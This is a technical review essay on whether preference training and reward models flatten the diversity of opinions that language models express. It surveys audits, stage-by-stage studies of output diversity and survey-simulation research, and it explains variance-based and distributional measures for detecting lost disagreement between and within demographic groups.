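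The researchers reason that a reward model should give two responses about equal scores if people rate them equally on average, even if different people prefer different ones. Otherwise training will favour one of them for no good reason. They found that the reward models' scores correlated less with average human ratings among responses of similar quality, and also among those people disagreed about most. They think reward models handle such cases badly because they treat quality as a single, shared standard.

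The drop in correlation is weak evidence for that explanation, because a reward model that is equally accurate everywhere could show most of the same drop. Correlation depends on how much the responses differ from one another. Suppose a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings overall. Among responses whose ratings are half as spread out, the correlation falls to 0.28 if the model's errors stay the same size.

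The same problem affects the responses with the most disagreement. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is highest when people use all five ratings equally often. Such ratings always average 3, so the most divisive responses necessarily have averages close to 3. With 25 raters and ratings spread that widely, the standard error of the average is about 0.28 points. Much of the remaining variation in their averages is therefore chance, which no reward model could predict. The smallest subset, the most divisive 2%, has only 15 responses.

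Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to the Artificial Hivemind paper's better-known claim that different language models write much the same things. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, they argue that a measure of similarity means little without a realistic baseline. They didn't examine the reward-model test, but it needs a baseline for the same reason. A useful baseline would be the correlation an equally accurate reward model would achieve on each subset.

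A more direct test could use the 25 judgements on each pair to estimate the share of people who prefer each response, then compare it with the share that the reward model's scores imply. This would show whether the score gaps are too large for divisive pairs, without the distortion that comes from selecting similar responses. Jiang and colleagues measure only whether the scores follow the average person, so even a perfect correlation would not show whether the scores reflect the disagreement around that average.

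### A bias in what people see

Reward models for images can favour some groups in another way. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined models that score how well a picture fits a prompt or how much people would like it. They started with generated pictures of people from different ethnic groups, using prompts that didn't mention ethnicity, such as "a photo of a doctor". They then repeatedly adjusted the random noise the image generator starts from to raise the reward.

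When researchers raised the reward from two models trained on human preferences, many of the people in the pictures who had appeared non-White appeared White by the end: 89% with HPS and 76% with ImageReward. Most people who had appeared White at the start still did. The shift towards White faces largely disappeared when the researchers lowered the reward instead. In sets of closely matched pictures, both models also ranked White faces highest on average, even when the prompt was an unflattering word such as "dishonest". The exact percentages depend on the accuracy of an automatic classifier, which judged ethnicity by comparing each picture with photographs of people who had stated their own.

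This bias concerns who appears in the picture, not whose judgements the scores match. HPS could agree equally often with Black and White annotators and still make most doctors in the images White. A text reward model could also agree with one group far more than another without favouring responses about that group. An audit of agreement therefore cannot replace checking what the rewarded content depicts.

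### When unequal agreement means lost diversity

A reward model can agree with one group more than another even when no other ranking would agree more with either group. Suppose that 90% of the residents in the car-free example prefer A, as before, but 60% of the commuters now do too. A reward model that ranks A first agrees with 90% of the residents and 60% of the commuters, a disparity of 30 percentage points. Because most people in both groups prefer A, ranking B first would lower the model's agreement with each. The disparity arises because the commuters disagree more among themselves, which means their within-group variance is larger.

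Comparing each group's rate of agreement with the highest rate that any ranking could achieve for that group separates this case from a real conflict:

| Prefer A (centre / suburbs) | Agreement when A ranks first | Best possible for each group | Shortfall | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% | 90% / 60% | 90% / 60% | 0 / 0 points | 30 points |
| 90% / 30% | 90% / 30% | 90% / 70% | 0 / 40 points | 60 points |

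In the second row, the reward model disagrees with most commuters, which accounts for 40 of the 60 points of disparity. Calculating these figures requires many people from each group to judge the same responses. PRISM usually contains only one person's judgement of each pair, so it can't provide the figures for Li and colleagues' audit.

A small disparity isn't necessarily a good sign either. A reward model that assigned scores at random would agree with every group half the time and have no disparity, so an audit should report the level of agreement as well as the disparity. Even when agreement is equal across groups, the same minority view may lose in every group.

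The demographic audits are therefore better evidence that reward models serve groups unequally than that they lose diversity. They make it likely that many reward models agree with people from some regions and ethnic groups several percentage points more often than with people from others, at least on PRISM. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence of lost diversity, because it found that the size of a score gap hardly reflected whether people were divided. But it didn't compare demographic groups, so it doesn't show whether the lost judgements belonged to any particular group.

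## Whether training on reward narrows the judgements a model expresses

Users see what the policy writes after training, not the reward model's scores, so disagreement lost in the reward model affects them only if the loss carries over to the policy's output. The theory predicts that it will, because a small β turns a modest majority into near-unanimity. But real training stops short of the theoretical optimum and includes other steps that could also narrow the output. Comparing a finished model with people can show that its output is too narrow, but not which step narrowed it. The most informative studies therefore measure the same model before and after a given step.

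Later work often cites two studies from 2023. According to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Robert Kirk and colleagues (not the Kirk who led PRISM) found that RLHF makes responses less varied, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Santurkar and colleagues used OpinionQA to study whose opinions models express. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, summarise the answer as younger, liberal people from rich, educated Western democracies. The two findings are separate because output can become less varied without moving towards any group's opinions.

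The finding about opinions is also the less secure of the two. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo gave 39 models multiple-choice survey questions and found that the order and labels of the options governed their responses. After a correction for this, the models no longer differed from one another, and their answers were spread almost evenly over the options. Models then matched a group better the more evenly that group's answers were spread, regardless of how developers had trained them. Elle's audit of reward models may have the same weakness.

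### Individuals or noise?

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compares five pairs of small open models to find out whether a simulated population contains different individuals or one individual repeated with random variation. One model in each pair had gone through alignment training on preferences from people or another AI model.

In the first task, people had twice chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". The measure of diversity for a word is:

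diversity = average over individuals of |difference between own two answers − difference from other people's answers| / √2

The differences are perceived distances between colours. If two people's answers differ no more than one person's first and second answers do, the result is close to zero, and everyone could be drawing on the same associations. People averaged 15.82.

Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 individuals with each model. They either raised the temperature, which makes word choice more random, or added text to the prompt that described a person, was irrelevant or was scrambled. No model reached the human score. The aligned models generally scored the same as their unaligned counterparts or lower, and the estimated effect of alignment was −0.495. If that figure is in the units of the measure, most of the shortfall from the human score existed before alignment.

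The second task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model grouped the answers to estimate whether people shared one concept of each thing or held several. The probability that they held several was 43% for animals and 69% for American politicians. In the simulated populations, alignment lowered this probability by about 8 percentage points, and the models mostly did not show more division over politicians than over animals. Two simulated individuals disagreed at least as often as two people do, but their answers mostly did not form distinct points of view.

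This is limited evidence about RLHF. Only one of the aligned models, Llama 2 Chat, was trained on human preferences, and Murthy and colleagues discarded the results of its unaligned counterpart, Llama 2, in both tasks because too many of its answers were invalid. The other aligned models learned from AI-generated preferences, mostly through direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. OpenChat and Starling are the only usable pair in which the extra training step involved a reward model.

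### One model, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues traced where variety disappears in Olmo 3, an open language model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the starting model's variety:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating examples | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
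|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before any training on preferences or rewards. Think was trained to imitate about 2.3 million examples generated by only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute its large early loss of variety to that narrow source. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model, was then trained to imitate examples from more sources, and recovered some of the variety.

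On PRISM's prompts, Think lost 78% of its variety, one of the steepest falls. But according to a classifier, its responses to the same prompt still tended to contradict one another, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different positions or incoherence. Measuring similarity in meaning doesn't answer that question, which is the important one for the range of judgements a model expresses.

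Karouzos and colleagues didn't test a reward model trained on human preferences. The reinforcement learning stage of Think and Instruct used rewards that a program can check, with no KL penalty. The models that Olmo 3 imitated were already fully trained, so their examples may have passed on narrowness from earlier training on rewards. The order of the stages also matters. Direct preference optimisation removed far more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had less variety left. This may help explain why earlier studies disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite one that attributes it to the reward step in creative tasks, another to direct preference optimisation in storytelling, and a third to imitation in reasoning.

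Some of the lost variety was in incorrect responses. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the decline remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on programming problems. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all their variety but won only about half the time. Better stories may justify losing some variety. With contested opinions, people don't agree on which responses are mistakes, so mistakes can't be excluded in the same way.

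### Better on agreement, worse on division

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, compared models before and after instruction tuning by asking them to predict how people answer. They combined 20 datasets, covering subjects from moral dilemmas to economic choices, and scored each prediction as follows:

score = 100 · (1 − distance from people's answers / average distance of an even split from people's answers)

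A perfect prediction scores 100, and predictions no better than an even split score 0 on average. With two options, the distance is the difference in percentage points.

Tuning improved predictions on questions where people largely agreed and worsened them where people were divided. Suppose a model predicts that 98% of people will choose A. If 90% do, the prediction is 8 points off, while predicting an even split would be 40 points off. If only 60% do, the prediction is 38 points off, while an even split would be 10 points off. The same overconfident prediction is therefore much better than an even split on the first question and much worse on the second. Hu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to tuning making models better at following instructions, which improves their predictions, but also making those predictions more concentrated, which worsens them.

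Tuned models above about 10 billion parameters did better overall than their untuned counterparts, while several smaller ones did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8.

The comparison is complicated because Hu and colleagues took the untuned models' predictions from the probabilities they gave each option but asked the tuned models to state percentages. A model might correctly state that 60% of people prefer A and still argue for A every time a user asks. So the results concern what tuned models can predict about people's judgements, which may be more varied than the judgements the models express. Instruction tuning also includes several stages, so its effect can't be attributed to reward training.

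### Can more training bring the variety back?

In two studies, training already aligned models further had opposite results. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each defined by 26 attributes, and had the models answer a 44-question personality test as each persona. They compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of those Americans who are about as close to at least one simulated persona as to their nearest fellow participants.

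Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. It was 0.64 for Qwen3-32B, 0.56 for a version fine-tuned to play characters, and 0.38 for a version that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the fine-tuned version themselves to approximate an intermediate stage of the reinforcement-learning version, so these aren't three checkpoints of a single model. Reinforcement learning made the answers vary in more independent ways, but the population moved further from the human one.

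A single test could also mislead. A version of Llama fine-tuned on literary characters chose the middle answer for 84% of the personality questions, yet used the widest range of answers of any model on moral dilemmas. The models that followed their assigned traits most faithfully exaggerated them. Their personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations, whereas personality researchers call a difference of two "huge". Xiao, Zhang and colleagues had no models from before alignment, so they don't claim to know how much of the narrowness came from alignment.

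Training on real people's answers worked better. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment in which 929 Americans played attackers deciding which of two targets to strike. Each participant estimated the probability that new security measures protected the first target, the second or both. People gave 340 distinct combinations of estimates. GPT-4.1, prompted with each participant's demographics, produced 19. After fine-tuning on samples of the human data, it produced between 244 and 374.

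The smallest samples had about 30 people. Random noise alone could raise a count of distinct answers, but the distance between the model's distribution of answers and people's also fell by at least half in every ethnic group. The match stayed closest for White participants, even when Wang and colleagues drew the sample equally from all ethnic groups. None of the fine-tuned models reproduced the statistical relationships from the original experiment.

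*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) likewise reports mixed effects across groups. Using human answers to adjust models' predicted opinion distributions improved their match with human opinion by 16.3% on average but made it worse for some groups. Narrow output is therefore at least partly reversible. This is little evidence of what caused the narrowing, because a model can learn to vary its answers again whichever training stage made them uniform.

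### The reward model's own share

None of the studies described here isolates how much a reward model trained on human preferences contributes to any narrowing. They change the examples, the preferences, the training method or several of these. Comparing a policy before and after RLHF wouldn't be enough either, since the optimiser can narrow the output even if the reward model's scores are accurate.

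One could separate the reward model's effect from the optimiser's by training several copies of the same starting model with the same prompts, optimiser and β, changing only the reward model. One reward model might learn from the majority's choice on each pair of responses and another from every annotator's choice. Any consistent difference between the resulting policies would come from the reward models. Repeating the training with other values of β would show the optimiser's contribution. One would also need to classify the positions the policies take and compare them with the judgements of people from known groups on the same questions.

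### Ordinary predictors narrow opinion too

Comparisons between finished models and people are the weakest evidence about cause but by far the most common. Most come from research on "silicon sampling", which uses language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Ku and colleagues gave three models a Taiwanese voter's demographic details, the voter's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey, and the overall distribution of answers. The models then predicted the voter's answers to 14 other questions.

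For comparison, Ku and colleagues trained two ordinary statistical predictors on about 960 of the survey's respondents at a time. One was a logistic regression that used only demographics. The other was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that used demographics and the 28 answers.

| Predictor | Answers predicted exactly | Spread of predictions relative to people |
|---|---|---|
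| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |

Ku and colleagues call the last column a variance ratio, but it is a ratio of standard deviations, so 0.85 corresponds to about 72% of the human variance. The ratio pools all respondents, so it doesn't separate differences between groups from differences within them.

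The random forest was not trained on a reward, yet its predictions varied less than those of two of the language models. Limited information alone can make predictions less varied. In the car-free example, the best forecast from someone who knows only where people live is 90% for every resident and 30% for every commuter. Those forecasts have a variance of 0.09, against 0.24 for people's actual choices. In Ku and colleagues' test, the regression had the least information about each person, and its predictions varied the least.

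A realistic spread doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. On a question about whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, gpt-oss spread its answers 1.24 times as widely as people did, but predicted only 28% of people's answers exactly. Removing safety behaviour raised the average ratio of model spread to human spread from 0.85 to 0.90 in gpt-oss but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.45 in Gemma3.

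Limited information doesn't fully explain the narrowing. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) used models from three families to simulate people making the same choices between policy proposals that 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians had made. They placed the real and simulated people on a two-dimensional map, with people who made similar choices close together. In the main comparisons, the variance in the simulated people's positions was only 0.4–10.5% of the variance in the real people's positions.

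In Chile, a statistical predictor that used the proposals' popularity and people's demographics got 68.7% of choices right, compared with 67.9% for one that used popularity alone. Demographics added so little that even a good predictor would predict much the same answers for most people. But the language models matched only 53–61% of the same choices, so they predicted poorly even allowing for how little demographics reveal. Across the three countries, swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12–31% of the models' answers.

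Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also labelled the ends of the left–right scale in one model's prompts, which made the model's political divisions look much more like people's. In Chile, the correlation between the model's divisions and people's rose from −0.44 to 0.41, but the simulated population became even narrower. A model can apparently reproduce the conflict between left and right while losing most of the other ways people differ.

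### Group differences that shrink or grow

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) used ten surveys from the United States and Canada to test how three leading models represent groups defined by sex, age, education, ethnicity, income and employment. When told to answer as a member of a group, the models were less accurate than if they had given every group the survey's average answer. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for ethnic minorities. Depending on the topic, they understated or exaggerated differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most.

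One simple habit could produce both errors. Suppose a model always gives the most common answer in the group it is imitating:

| Prefer A (centre / suburbs) | Model's answers | Real difference | Model's difference | Model's average error | Error if both groups get the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 30% | 100% / 0% | 60 points | 100 points | 20 points | 30 points |
| 90% / 60% | 100% / 100% | 30 | 0 | 25 | 15 |
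| 65% / 55% | 100% / 100% | 10 | 0 | 40 | 5 |

The model exaggerates the difference between the two groups when their majorities disagree and erases it when they agree. The overall average is hard to beat in the last row because the groups barely differ, and real demographic groups are usually closer to that row than to the first. Ratto doesn't establish that models work this way, but the example shows that exaggerating and erasing differences can have the same cause.

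Other results fit parts of this pattern. Smith's Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models mostly understate group differences. In its two surveys, the median model's group differences were about a fifth the size of those people reported, and the models missed 55% of the real differences altogether. But they sometimes reversed a difference between religious groups or overstated one between income groups.

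The tendency to settle on one answer is easier to see when the focus is on individual answers rather than groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared how often people and models chose a given action in everyday situations. Where people were split about evenly, many models differed from them by nearly 50 points, the largest gap possible with an even split, so each of these models almost always chose the same action. The gap shrank as people came closer to agreement. Amplification by the optimiser would produce this pattern, but so would imitating examples that contain only one kind of answer.

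Zhong and colleagues found that giving models demographic profiles led most of them to exaggerate differences between groups. With these profiles, six of the seven models also produced less variation within groups than people do, with within-group variance ratios from 0.49 to 0.75. After a conversation, only two models still exaggerated group differences, but all seven had too little variation within groups. Five models would therefore have passed a check for exaggerated group differences even though their simulated group members were too much alike.

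## How variance can measure lost disagreement

A model can exaggerate the differences between groups and still make the members of each group too alike, so a single figure for "diversity" can't describe what it has lost. Variance is more useful because it divides exactly into a part between groups and a part within them. A reward model's scores aren't tied to any group, however, so one first has to decide whose judgements the variance describes.

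### Whose variance?

The gap between two scores implies a split of opinion, and one option is to compare the variance of that split with the variance of people's real choices. In the car-free example, the gap of 0.41 implies a total variance of 0.24, while a gap of 5 would imply a variance below 0.01. The comparison tests whether the scores retain the right amount of disagreement overall, but it gives no information about groups.

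An auditor could instead calculate how often the reward model agrees with each group and how much those rates vary between groups. On a single pair of responses, this variance depends only on people's choices. Suppose 90% of residents and 30% of commuters prefer response A. A reward model that ranks A first agrees with 90% of residents and 30% of commuters, and one that ranks B first agrees with 10% and 70%. The variance is 0.09 either way, the same as the between-group variance of people's own choices. Over many pairs, the variance also depends on the reward model, because the model may agree with most residents on some pairs and most commuters on others. The variance then measures how evenly the model agrees with the groups, not how much of their disagreement it retains.

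With enough data, developers can fit a separate reward model for each group and compare the shares that the models imply. If those shares are 90% and 30%, the between-group variance is 0.09, which measures the disagreement that a single score leaves out. Developers need to compare shares because raw scores have no common scale. Adding 5 to every score in the residents' model would change none of its predictions but would make the two groups look far apart.

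One can also measure the variance of the judgements in the responses that a reward model ranks highest. Suppose the starting model writes 16 responses to the question about the city centre, each equally likely to argue for or against closure, and the reward model scores every response in favour above every response against. The top response will then oppose closure only when all 16 do, which happens in about one case in 65,000, so the variance is practically zero, compared with 0.24 for people. This measure comes closest to what a trained policy would express, but it also depends on what the starting model writes. Measuring variance between groups this way requires naming a group in each prompt, which makes it a test of steerable pluralism.

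None of these quantities is "reward variance", a term that researchers use for a statistic about training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for one prompt, one reward model and one policy:

reward variance = average over the policy's responses of (r(x, y) − average score)²

Reward variance measures how widely the reward model's scores vary across the responses that the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes training slow, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks responses. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer.

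The two kinds of variance are easy to confuse because they can share a formula. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) analyses GRPO, a common training algorithm, and finds that its learning signal is strongest where reward variance is highest. On a pass-or-fail task, this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of one model's sampled answers that pass, and it peaks at 0.25 when half of them pass. A question that divides people evenly also has a variance of 0.25, but there p is the share of people who choose a given answer.

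Reward variance can also change while everyone's opinions stay the same. If the policy produces A and B equally often, the gap of 0.41 gives a reward variance of 0.041. If training then leads the policy to produce A 98% of the time, the variance falls to 0.003. Doubling every score would quadruple the variance. High reward variance is therefore not evidence that a reward model preserves disagreement.

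### Between groups and within them

Suppose that group g makes up a share w of the population, that a share p_g of its members approve of a response, and that p is the overall share who approve. The total variance, p(1 − p), is the sum of two parts:

between-group variance = sum over groups of w · (p_g − p)²

within-group variance = sum over groups of w · p_g(1 − p_g)

Statisticians call this the law of total variance. It also holds for ratings on a scale, with each group's average rating in place of p_g and the variance of its members' ratings in place of p_g(1 − p_g).

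Take four groups of equal size, of whom 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% approve. The overall share is 50%, and the two parts are:

between-group variance = (0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.3²) / 4 = 0.05

within-group variance = (0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.20

The total variance is 0.25. Even though approval is four times as common in one group as in another, differences between groups account for only a fifth of the disagreement. Real demographic groups usually differ much less, so total variance would barely change if those differences disappeared.

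The result depends on the choice of groups. Dividing them more finely can only raise the between-group part and lower the within-group part, so a comparison between a model and people has to use the same groups for both. The result also depends on how much weight each group gets. If 5% of the population approve at a rate of 90% and everyone else at 40%, the between-group variance is 0.012 when weighted by population but 0.063 when both groups count equally. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) weights countries equally so that the size of each national sample doesn't affect the result. Equal weights make the loss of a small group's views easier to see, but the total no longer describes the population.

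On a yes-or-no question, the overall share of yes answers determines the total variance, so if a model gets that share right, any variance it loses between groups is added within them. The average rating doesn't determine the total variance in the same way, so ratings can lose variance both between and within groups. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares simulated and real answers to a questionnaire in eight groups defined by age and education. On the part about PCs, the simulated answers had 43% of the human variance between groups and 39% of the variance within them. On the part about mobile devices, they had 58% and 45%. Reporting the two ratios separately shows that the simulated people were too alike both across groups and within each one.

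### Too little, too much and the wrong way round

Three imaginary models show what a variance ratio can and can't detect. Each predicts the share of the four groups that will approve:

| | Approval in the four groups | Between-group variance | Between-group ratio | Within-group ratio | Average error per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 / 40 / 60 / 80% | 0.050 | 1 | 1 | 0 points |
| Flattened model | 45 / 48 / 52 / 55% | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1.24 | 16.5 |
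| Exaggerated model | 0 / 30 / 70 / 100% | 0.145 | 2.9 | 0.53 | 15 |
| Reversed model | 80 / 60 / 40 / 20% | 0.050 | 1 | 1 | 40 |

All three models predict 50% approval overall, so a comparison with the population as a whole would find no fault in any of them.

A check that only set a minimum for the between-group ratio would reject the flattened model and pass the exaggerated one. The exaggerated model has lost nearly half of the variance within groups, and it predicts that nobody in the first group approves when a fifth of its members do. Its ratio of 2.9 doesn't mean that it has preserved more disagreement than people have, so a variance check needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

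The reversed model would pass even a two-sided check, because its variance between and within groups is exactly right even though it is wrong about every group. The check therefore needs to be paired with a check of each group's error. Errors alone aren't enough either, because the flattened and exaggerated models have almost the same average error but need opposite corrections. For comparison, predicting 50% for every group would give an average error of 20 points, so the flattened model has learned very little about the groups.

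Correlating a model's group shares with people's would also reveal the reversed model, whose correlation is −1. However, the flattened and exaggerated models would both score 0.998, since correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences. The slope of a line fitted through the four points reflects both direction and size. It is 0.17 for the flattened model, 1.7 for the exaggerated one and −1 for the reversed one, where 1 is correct. But a model that overestimated approval by 15 points in every group would also have a slope of 1, so the errors are still needed alongside the slope.

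In practice, many researchers check averages and not spread. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 studies that used language models to simulate people. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half assessed how much behaviour varied. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a study of simulated consumers, reports both. Its measure of error is Glass's Δ:

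Δ = (model's average − human average) / human standard deviation

It also reports the model's standard deviation divided by people's. This ratio was below 1 in all twelve combinations of model set-up and marketing test, and below 0.5 whenever the models had received no evidence about real consumers.

### Noise in small groups

People's opinions come from samples, and small samples make groups look more different than they are. If 20% of a group approve and one asks 50 members, the 95% confidence interval for the group's share runs from about 9% to 31%. The error can go in either direction, but squaring makes every error positive, so on average sampling adds to the between-group variance. With K groups of equal size and n people in each, the expected addition is:

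noise = (1 − 1/K) · average of p_g(1 − p_g) / n

For the four groups of 50 people each, this is 0.75 · 0.20 / 50 = 0.003, so the measured between-group variance would average 0.053 instead of 0.050.

That error is small, but the same noise could hide most of the flattened model's failure. With 50 answers per group, noise adds 0.0037 to the model's true between-group variance of 0.0015, which raises the measured ratio from 0.03 to about 0.10. The problem is worse on questions that hardly divide the groups. If the approval rates in four groups are 48%, 49%, 51% and 52%, the true between-group variance is 0.00025, and noise adds about 15 times that amount.

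The remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it from both the human and the model variance before dividing one by the other. (Using the observed shares and n − 1 in place of n makes the estimate correct on average.) The corrected variance can be negative if the groups happened to differ less than chance alone would predict, and the question then has no sensible ratio. Summing the corrected variances over many questions before dividing avoids this problem. An average of separate ratios, by contrast, can depend almost entirely on one question with a tiny denominator. Questions on which the groups agree should stay in the sum because a model that produces differences there amplifies stereotypes, as Wu and Bodhwani point out.

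Generating more answers from a model reduces the noise in its figures but not in people's, and can give a false impression of precision. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate this with a question to which 40% of people and 60% of simulated people answer yes. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true 40%. With about 18, the interval excludes 40%, and more answers only narrow it around the wrong value. Huang and colleagues look for the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain the human share on most of a set of test questions. They interpret this as the number of human respondents the model is worth, so a thousand answers from a model worth 20 people should not be treated as a sample of a thousand people.

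A permutation test checks whether the groups differ more than they would by chance. It shuffles the group labels among all the people, recalculates the between-group variance and repeats this thousands of times. For 200 people in four groups, on a question that divides them evenly, the shuffled values average about 0.004 and exceed 0.010 only 5% of the time. A measured value of 0.053 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The flattened model's measured value would typically be about 0.005, so the test would usually not detect any difference between its groups.

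When many such tests are run, some differences will look significant by luck. Zhong and colleagues ran 42 permutation tests of homogenisation, one for each combination of seven models and six demographic attributes. They expressed each result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the real figure exceeded the average of the shuffled ones. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving about 0.001 here. Their conclusion about five of the models still held at that threshold.

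Testing whether a model's between-group variance matches people's requires a confidence interval, which bootstrapping can supply but a permutation test can't. Bootstrapping repeatedly resamples each group's members at random, allowing repeats and keeping all of a person's answers together, and recalculates the variance each time. In the four-group example, the interval for people's between-group variance would run from roughly 0.025 to 0.075, so a perfect model could have a ratio anywhere between about 0.7 and 2 on that one question. Distinguishing moderate flattening from none would require more people or more questions.

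Bootstrapping also adds noise, because each new sample is drawn from another sample. Chae and colleagues found that this made their simulated countries look more different from one another. Their intervals therefore make it harder to conclude that a model flattens differences and slightly too easy to conclude that it exaggerates them.

Two halves of the same population should match each other as well as any model could match them, so comparing the halves gives a reference point. Zhong and colleagues estimated their human baseline this way. With 50 people per group, sampling error alone would make a perfect model appear to miss each of the four groups by about 5 points.

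### Measures that researchers have published

Published measures of spread often have similar names but different definitions. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, define Demographic Sensitivity as:

sensitivity = average over groups of (group's average score − overall average score)²

Naseem and colleagues gave three language models prompts with demographic profiles attached and had the models score how unsafe each prompt was. They calculate the variance between groups, but they don't divide it by a figure from human judgements, and they treat lower values as better. A model that gave every group identical scores would get a perfect 0, even on questions that divide people. That scoring makes sense if any difference between groups would be a mistake, but it favours the loss of differences that a test for lost disagreement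 should detect.

Their results don't fit the formula either. They report a sensitivity for GPT-4o of 0.119 in a table and 0.092 in the text, but the group averages they list for it all lie between 0.36 and 0.46. Averages that close together have a variance below 0.01, which is less than either reported sensitivity.

Some "variance ratios" are ratios of standard deviations, which makes a loss of variance look smaller. Zhong and colleagues define their within-group ratio this way, so a ratio of 0.7 would mean that 49% of the human variance remained. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports median ratios of standard deviations of 0.49, 0.63, 0.58 and 0.99 for four combinations of model and dataset. The corresponding variance ratios are 0.24, 0.40, 0.34 and 0.98. The last figure comes from GPT-3's simulation of an American election survey, in which exactly half of the outcomes varied less than they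 did in people's answers. A median near 1 could mean that most outcomes had about the right spread, or that outcomes with too little spread offset those with too much.

For answers without a natural order, such as a choice between political parties, researchers can use the variation ratio, which is the share of people who don't give the most common answer. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) applies it to simulated American voters' views on abortion and immigration. In one comparison, the ratio was below 0.05 in 80% of the subgroups that GPT-4 simulated, so more than 95% of each of those subgroups gave the same answer. Real subgroups were much more divided. The ratio measures disagreement only within groups, and it doesn't show how the minority's answers are distributed.

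Zhong and colleagues measure exaggeration by dividing the average distance between groups in the model's answers by the average distance in people's answers. If distances are measured between group averages, the ratio is 0.17 for the flattened model and 1.7 for the exaggerated one, about the square roots of their variance ratios. But they use each group's median answer, rounded to one of the options. On a yes-or-no question, the median is "no" for the two groups with less than 50% approval and "yes" for the other two. These medians are the same for people and both models, so the ratio would be 1 for each model. The longer scales in the World Values Survey reduce the problem, but small shifts in opinion can still leave a median unchanged or move it by a whole step.

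### Comparing whole distributions

Two populations can have the same average and variance but disagree in different ways. Suppose that half of one population rate a response 2 out of 5 and the other half rate it 4. In a second population, three-quarters rate it 3, an eighth rate it 1 and an eighth rate it 5. Both have an average of 3 and a variance of 1, although the first is split into two camps and the second mostly agrees. Telling them apart requires a measure that compares whole distributions.

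The Wasserstein distance is the average number of steps along the scale that one would have to move people's answers to turn one distribution into the other. For these two populations it is 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. The divergence ignores the order of the answers. If everyone rates a response 5, a model that predicts 4 for everyone and one that predicts 1 both have a divergence of 1, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 4.

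Researchers usually use these measures to compare a model's answers with people's, one group at a time, to measure error. Chae and colleagues also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure spread. Their Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP) is the average divergence of the model's answers for each country from its average across all the countries, divided by the same figure for people. A CDP below 100% means that the model's answers differ less between countries than people's do, and one above 100% means that they differ more.

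They replaced the answers of six countries in the World Values Survey with the average of all six. The altered data's divergence from the real answers was only 9% of the median divergence for the language models they tested, and on a personality test in three countries it was 2%. Ordinary error measures depend so little on national differences that data without any would look far more accurate than a typical simulation.

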